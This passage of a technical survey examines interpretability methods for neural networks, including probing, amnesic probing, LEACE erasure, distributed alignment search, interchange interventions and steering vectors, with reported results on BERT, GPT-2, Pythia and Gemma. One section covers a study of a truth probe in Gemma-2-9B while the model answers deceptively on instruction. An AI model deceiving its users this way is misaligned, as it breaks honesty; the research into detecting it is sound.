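The method also requires that different rules would have produced different training data. The robot's rules meet this requirement, because changing them changes the final grids. Parts of speech don't meet it, because a researcher can label "dog" an adverb, as in a control task, without changing the English text. A network trained on that text would also be unchanged, so $\text{acc}(M', M)$ equals $\text{acc}(M, M)$ and the measured contribution is zero, however well the network represents grammar. A valid baseline would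 have to specify what English text would look like if "dog" really were an adverb. Jin and Rinard conclude that any measurement is biased when a task has only one correct labelling. For parts of speech, researchers can still compare a probe with what simple features such as word identity predict.

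## Whether the network uses information a probe can read

A network can carry information it never uses, as the toy Network 2 did in its Z unit. But someone wired that network by hand, and one might expect training to leave out whatever the task doesn't need.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this expectation on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of sentence pairs, they selected the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose the answer. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense on separate sentences that included both tenses. They did the same for whether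 the subject and the object were singular or plural. For one of their recurrent networks, the probes scored as follows (chance is 50%):

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe can't have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property differed between its training and test sentences. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it stayed above chance and about the same for both networks. The networks also kept pure noise. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter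 "c" into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance.

So a network can encode a property that its task doesn't need. But Ravichander and colleagues did not change any activations, so they did not test whether the networks responded to the property anyway.

### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting the information and measuring whether the network got worse. Their deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

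1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the activations. Call its weight matrix $W$.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors $h$ for which $Wh = 0$. The projection is $h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The probe now gives every input the same scores.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, project again, and repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
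4. Let the network continue from the projected activations and measure how its output changes.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicts the word at each position. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since almost any deletion does some damage. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly when they were visible in the input.

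| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
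| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not worsen its predictions, even though probes could read that information well. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and deleted the same information from its middle layers, its predictions got worse.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was 0.085. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated, but with six properties only a very strong correlation would be detectable, and the number of directions deleted ranged from 22 to 738. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence that how well a probe can decode a property can differ from how much the network uses it.

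The kind of error matters as well as the number. With the words hidden, deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also put nouns and verbs in place of grammatical words more often, such as "rotate" for "and". It made this error on 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the deletion, and on 3,982 after. A network that has lost part-of-speech information should make this error, so the result is better evidence that BERT used the information than a drop in accuracy alone.

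### Deleting too little

Many experimenters delete only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows why this can mislead. Suppose a layer stores a variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it reads the first copy and stays the same if it reads the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs $y$, because the layer still contains $y$.

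The paper reports this pattern in small networks that track a running state, such as whether a string has had an odd or even number of 1s. On two such tasks, deleting the probe's direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which would usually count as evidence that the networks didn't use the state. Deleting directions repeatedly, as in INLP, removed between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. The paper therefore recommends training a new probe after every deletion to check that the information is gone.

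A later layer may rebuild information that was deleted from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, leaving the input words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

### Deleting too much

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise the opposite objection, that a probe also picks up features that merely correlate with its target. They prove this can happen even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

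Deleting the direction found by a gender probe can harm a profession classifier that never uses gender. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for a person's profession and one for their gender, and the classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first coordinate alone. The data contain four equally common activations: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The sign of the second coordinate always gives the gender. Many methods for training probes look for the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. A probe that uses only the second coordinate has a margin of 1, and one that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of $\sqrt{2}$, so these methods favour the equally weighted probe. Deleting its direction moves the first two activations to (0, 0) and the others to (−2, 2) and (2, −2). The first coordinate is now zero for half the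 inputs, so the classifier does no better than chance on them, and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained language classifiers. They trained each classifier on data in which the concept had only one value, so that it could not learn to rely on the concept, and then applied INLP. In natural language inference, the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried between negation and the answer, except zero. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used negation.

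The control with random directions doesn't catch this error, because random directions seldom coincide with the features the task needs. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back after the deletion and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the damage. But for coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97%, higher than before the deletion. The labels evidently gave BERT help it didn't have originally, so the recovery doesn't show that the deletion removed only parts of speech.

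### Erasure in one step

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the repeated probes with a formula. They prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of Z. Equal averages are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each activation with its class average can't raise a linear probe's loss. If the averages are all equal, the probe then receives the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant guess.

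LEACE makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

$$r(h) = h - M^{+} P M\,(h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and $M$ rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with Z, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

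In the example with professions, LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged and replaces the second with minus the first. The classifier keeps its perfect accuracy, and a linear probe can no longer find the gender. This works because profession and gender are uncorrelated across the four activations. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) were more common than the other two, profession would help predict gender, and any method that stops all linear probes would have to alter the profession coordinate. So a better formula can't fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that blocks linear probes while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task's labels.

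Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with different deletion methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
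|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the results for those two are not evidence that the network uses them. With LEACE, targeted deletion did more damage for all three, but the effects were much smaller than with INLP. Erasing coarse parts of speech did 4 points of damage with LEACE and 21 with INLP, which suggests that most of the damage from INLP was unrelated to parts of speech.

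LEACE does so little damage that Belrose and colleagues could erase part-of-speech information from every layer of a language model in turn, so that later layers couldn't rebuild it. The prediction loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no effect. They conclude that language models rely heavily on this information. In Pythia-12B, however, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Missing grammatical information can hardly explain why the model did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Some of the loss probably arose because the later layers received activations unlike any in training.

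LEACE also leaves non-linear traces. In the toy Network 1, the average activation is (½, ½) whether Z is 0 or 1, so LEACE would change nothing, and another layer could still compute Z. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is impossible to prevent every non-linear function from recovering a variable without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain Z in encrypted form.

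### Truth and toxicity in language models

Recent experiments on large language models delete individual features, which are directions from a long list learned by a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool. The tool rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of these features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

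Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 9%. So the probe reads a mixture of features, some of which affect the answer much more than others. It's also unclear whether the influential features represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so they may just make the network more likely to answer "True".

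*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper split between the features that raised a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and those that influenced the next token. Deleting the features that influenced only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the next tokens. Deleting those that influenced only the next token changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8. The researchers selected the two groups for these influences, so some separation was to be expected. Deleting features that influenced both the score and the next token changed 38% of the tokens. Toxicity might also affect text beyond the next token.

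*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that a linear probe on Minerva-7B could distinguish true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but that an ablation based on the probe changed only three outputs, no more than a control did. A null result like this is evidence that the model doesn't use the information, but only if a newly trained probe also fails after the ablation. Otherwise, the model may be using a second copy of the information that the ablation didn't remove.

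### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one, as their example of refusal shows:

| Rung | Question | Claim it licenses | Claim it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
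| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request if its activations had been different? | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same holds for other requests |

A probe's score belongs on the first rung, even with a control task or a floor. Amnesic probing and LEACE reach the second rung because they measure the average effect of a deletion over many inputs. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, "encodes" can suggest that a model uses a variable when the researchers have only trained a probe.

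They place necessity on the third rung. A set of activations $S$ is necessary for the output on an input $x_0$ if deleting it would have changed that output:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0).$$

A researcher can easily check whether a particular deletion changes a network's output by running the network on the same input with and without the deletion. It is harder to decide which deletion corresponds to the network lacking Z. INLP and LEACE delete Z in different ways, and in BERT they gave very different estimates of how much coarse parts of speech matter.

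Removal can therefore support a limited claim of necessity. If a new probe fails after the deletion, and the deletion clearly harms performance more than a random one of the same size, then the network as trained needs something in the deleted directions at that layer, though this may be a correlate of Z rather than Z itself. If the deletion does no harm, the network doesn't need the linearly readable form of Z at that layer, but it may use a non-linear form or get Z from elsewhere. In one of the small networks in *Refit the Probe*, a new probe was close to chance after 23 deletions, and the network still solved the task perfectly well.

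Removing information about Z also tests only what happens when Z is missing. To test whether the output follows a different value of Z, researchers have to insert information, either by copying activations from another input (an interchange intervention) or by steering. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding treats use by the network as only one of the criteria a representation must meet.

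## Swapping internal states to test for a variable

To interpret an interchange intervention (also called activation patching), a researcher needs to predict how swapping in activations from another input should affect the output. Before the experiment, the researcher writes down an algorithm that contains the hypothesized variable Z and derives the prediction from it.

Take a task with four bits. The answer is 1 if both pairs of bits match or neither does, and 0 if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables: $B_1$ is 1 if the first two bits match, and $B_2$ is 1 if the last two match. The answer is 1 when $B_1 = B_2$. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this algorithm as their main example. A researcher can test whether certain hidden units in a network hold $B_1$ as follows:

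1. Run the network on a base input, 1011. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is 0.
2. Run it on a source input, 1110. The first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is again 0.
3. Run the base input once more, but give the chosen units the values they had on the source input.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. $B_1$ from the source is 1 and $B_2$ from the base is 1, so the answer should now be 1.

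Neither input gives a 1 by itself, so a network can't pass this test by repeating one of its earlier answers. The test also rules out some simpler hypotheses. If the chosen units held only the first bit, the swap would replace a 1 with a 1 and the answer would stay 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps, over many pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$, for which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

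$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{network after swap}(b,s) = \text{algorithm after swap}(b,s)\,\right].$$

When the match is perfect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define this using a translation $\tau$ from states of the network $\mathcal{L}$ to values of the variables in the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. For every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some part $I$ of the network to $i$,

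$$\tau\left(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\right) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\left(\tau(x)\right).$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

### Learning where the variable is

The test requires the researcher to know which part of the activations to swap, and a variable may not have units of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes whether two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Its hidden units are

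$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2 \sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher guesses that $h_1$ stores the first bit. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Swapping the first bit should make both bits 1 and the answer "true". But swapping $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still answers "false".

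The guess fails because each hidden unit mixes the two bits. Undoing the hidden layer's 20° rotation gives coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the hidden values become (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. Let $R$ be the rotation and $P$ a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The swap replaces the base activation $h_b$ with

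$$h' = R^\top\left[(I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\right],$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, this simplifies to $h' = h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$. DAS adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The rotation is an alignment map, the function that says which part of the activations corresponds to which variable.

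Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small three-layer network trained on a version of the four-bit task that used random vectors in place of bits. The network solved the task perfectly. They compared DAS with two methods that assign whole units to each variable, and measured IIA for swaps of both "same or different" variables. Chance IIA is about 0.5.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
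| DAS, 16 units per layer | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Search over groups of units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Whole units closest to the DAS solution | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation. Even so, the difference in layer 1 is large, and a researcher who tested only whole units would have missed the match.

A subspace can get a perfect score without encoding the proposed variable directly. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the proposed variable is whether the first word entails the second. DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation within that subspace split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT was storing the two words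 there, and swapping both of them also swaps the relation between them. The small network, in contrast, had apparently kept the relation and discarded the objects, because IIA was only 0.51 when the researchers looked for an object's identity inside its "same or different" subspace.

The same ambiguity would arise in a network that copies the bits $a$ and $b$ into one layer and computes their XOR in the next. Swapping both bits in the first of these layers would pass the test for XOR, even though the network doesn't compute XOR until the second.

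### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can produce the predicted output even when the network doesn't use the swapped direction to carry the variable. For a swap to work, activations must differ along the direction, and changes along it must be able to affect the output. DAS can get these two properties from two unrelated directions and add them together:

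- Activations differ along a disconnected direction, but later layers ignore it.
- Activations never vary along a dormant direction, but the output would change if they did.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. An input $x$ gives the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$. The swap is along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third unit. The difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base activations. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

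This is the output a researcher would expect if $v$ stored the input, and the same holds for every pair of inputs. But the third unit still has its old value of 1. The swap used the difference in the first unit to switch on the second unit, which is 0 on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues then found a case in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences that mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". An earlier study found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. It found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately.

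They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer, and swapped activations between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. The middle column below shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the repeated one. A value above 100% means the model prefers the repeated name on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
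|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the swap left out the disconnected part of the direction, which doesn't affect the MLP's output. Such parts are easy to find in this MLP because it has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect later layers. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and after further experiments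 on the mechanism, Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful to what the model does.

### Are these directions illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes most of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations normally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues regard this as simply a fact about the geometry of networks.

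They argue that the test for illusions would reject even the third unit of the toy network, which carries the input. The output responds only to the part of this unit's direction given by (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along that part alone, the output changes to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full change.

This calculation depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1, here $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. (Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their point.) But the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction also lies along (0, 2, 1), so that direction passes too, and the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network.

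Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about GPT-2. The learned direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they would count this as a failure to find the variable. In their own work on a larger model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components usually contribute to one answer, and three components with an effect of this size would be enough to flip it. Requiring a high IIA would have excluded this direction, but not the one in the toy network, where IIA is 100%.

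The comparison with the whole MLP suggests another check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask when a learned direction can change the output more than the whole state that contains it. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output. For small changes, a swap along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by about

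$$(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta),$$

and swapping the whole state changes it by $w^\top\Delta$. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, for example, swapping the whole state does nothing, because the output ignores the only coordinate that differs. Swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by ½. This is a disconnected direction combined with a dormant one.

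Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single DAS directions at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, swapping the learned direction changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole state did. At 4,300 places, swapping the direction had an effect even though swapping the whole state had no detectable effect, either alone or together with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

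The main cause was the training objective. DAS normally trains a direction to make the source's answer as probable as possible, so training favors larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. The problem also affects IIA. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places, the learned direction produced the source's answer significantly more often than the whole state did.

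They recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole state next to that of any learned direction. This immediately exposes the MLP direction in GPT-2. However, the check compares only the sizes of effects, so it misses the toy network's illusory direction, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole hidden layer. It also flags the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated by other means, because that direction's effect (140.7%) is larger than the whole state's (123.6%).

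### When the alignment map does the computing

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map. A circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, which solves the four-bit task with two hidden units, shows how much a more flexible map can do. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches. The circuit computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four bits, and the output copies it. Nothing downstream uses $D_1$, so swapping its value doesn't change the output, as with the Z unit in Network 2.

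Now describe the hidden layer with different coordinates. Keep $D_1$ as the first, and let the second be 1 when $D_1 = D_2$. The second coordinate then always equals $B_2$, although no unit stores $B_2$. Take the same base and source inputs as before:

| | $D_1$, $D_2$ | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 1011 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Source, 1110 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Base after swapping the first coordinate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

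After the swap, the map converts the new coordinates back to the original units by solving for $D_2$. Since the second coordinate is 1, $D_2$ must equal $D_1$, so it becomes 1. The output is then 1, as the algorithm predicts. This works for every pair of inputs because the alignment map itself computes the new answer and sets $D_2$ to it, so IIA is 100% for a variable that the circuit never uses.

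Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible in general. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- In every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
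- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the same task as the network is a perfect abstraction of it under some alignment map, when tested with swaps between real inputs. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can set one coordinate to the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and keep all other information in the remaining coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

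Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that such a map can be learned from data. They tested whether it can by using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the "same or different" task, rotations had worked well only in the early layers, but the flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. The drop that DAS showed in later layers therefore reflected the limits of rotations and wasn't evidence that the network had lost the information. On a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task, the best of five runs still exceeded 80% IIA.

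They repeated the experiment with Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to complete them. The flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, including the first few thousand steps, when the model couldn't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

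Sutter and colleagues compare this with the debate over probe capacity, since a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. A flexible alignment map can do something similar, even though its success depends on the network's own output. It can compute the answer and then write it into whichever activations produce that output. Rotations are less powerful, but they can also give misleading results. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, IIA stayed at chance for small hidden layers and rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

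Control tasks can help here too. CausalGym, a benchmark of intervention methods, reports selectivity for interventions as well as probes. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared its published results for nine model sizes and found that at seven of them, DAS was no more selective on the median task than swapping the whole state.

### Which maps should count

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes the map for the $D_1$, $D_2$ circuit, because checking whether two bits are equal is not a linear operation. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map rose during training at roughly the same time as the model's performance, as one would expect if IIA measured something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't derive a general principle from it. Their linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy.

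We also don't know in advance that a network stores a given variable linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation, but a search restricted to linear maps would be unlikely to find one. The restriction doesn't rule out dormant pathways either, because the misleading directions in the toy network and in GPT-2 were both linear.

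It is better to test a flexible map on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues tested their Pythia maps on new sentences containing names from the training data. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned what to do with particular names, much as a probe can memorise particular words. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. This is good evidence for those variables, because the maps had not been fitted to the behaviour they helped to predict.

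But generalisation doesn't rule out every artefact. A dormant pathway can work equally well for names the map has never seen, because it depends on a shift in the activations that all the examples share. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS directions for the Mary and John task on sentence templates that weren't used in training. In all 13 models where the comparison was possible, intervening on the direction still changed the output more than replacing the entire input did.

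Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the choice of map should depend on the explanation's purpose. If the aim is only to control one fixed behaviour, they are inclined to accept even a complicated map, because with it the experimenter knows how to set each variable and what will follow. On this view, the theorem is partly good news, since it guarantees that such controls exist. If the aim is to predict the network's behaviour in new situations, they require the map to pick out states that are "native" to how the network works.

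Their example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child uses the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows as soon as they can tell up from down. This prediction holds only if new objects produce the same internal "same or different" state as the old ones. An elaborate map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

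The paper doesn't define "native" precisely. It suggests that linear maps may be a reasonable choice for today's neural networks, and that brains may need a different one. For the $D_1$, $D_2$ circuit, though, an error in $D_1$ directly shows what the complicated map gets wrong. Suppose a fault makes $D_1$ indicate that the first pair matches when it doesn't. If the circuit used $B_1$, its answer would be wrong, but the answer stays right because the circuit never reads $D_1$. Mistakes that arise naturally in a network can therefore show whether a variable matters, without an alignment map to translate an intervention.

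### Rival explanations of one network

Even with a sensible map, more than one explanation may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches for one small XOR network. Sutter and colleagues cite that work to point out that a single algorithm can also fit several different parts of one network. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found the only algorithm, or the only place where the network stores a variable.

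The toy network of Makelov and colleagues has the same problem. They acknowledge that its "disconnected", "dormant" and "faithful" directions depend on the choice of coordinates, because under a rotation of the hidden layer the illusory direction becomes the faithful one. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a network computing $x - x + x$ copies its input in two different ways, and that either description is correct. The choice of coordinates is less arbitrary in GPT-2, because a rotation that made the MLP direction look faithful would have to mix the activations of separate components, which the model computes at different steps.

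Some rival algorithms predict different results for further swaps, so those swaps can distinguish between them. On the "same or different" task, Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. It solves the task just as well, but its IIA in layer 1 was 0.52, compared with 1.00 for the algorithm with both relations. A third algorithm, which stores only the first relation, scored up to 0.99 in a wider network. It is hardly a rival, because any network that computes both relations also computes the first. Swaps could not distinguish between the 159 matches in the XOR network, however, because all of them already fitted perfectly.

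## What steering shows about representation

An interchange intervention takes its new activations from a second input. Steering adds the same vector on every input. To make a steering vector, an experimenter writes pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, such as a formal and an informal version of the same request. They run the network on both, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences:

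$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right].$$

Researchers steer the model on a new input by replacing the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and then running the remaining layers. A positive $\alpha$ should make the output more formal, and a negative one less formal.

When this works, it is tempting to reason as follows:

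1. The vector $v$ is the difference between activations with and without a concept.
2. Adding $v$ makes the network's output express the concept.
3. So the network represents the concept as $v$.

Step 2 shows only that later layers respond to $v$. It doesn't establish the conclusion, which is that the network itself moves its activations along $v$ when the concept is present and that later layers read the concept from there. For example, a vector that makes the word "yes" more likely will make a language model agree with its users more often, even if the model has no variable for agreement. On Pearl's ladder of causation, as Joshi and colleagues apply it, steering supports a claim about what adding $v$ does under the tested conditions.

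### Many vectors with the same effect

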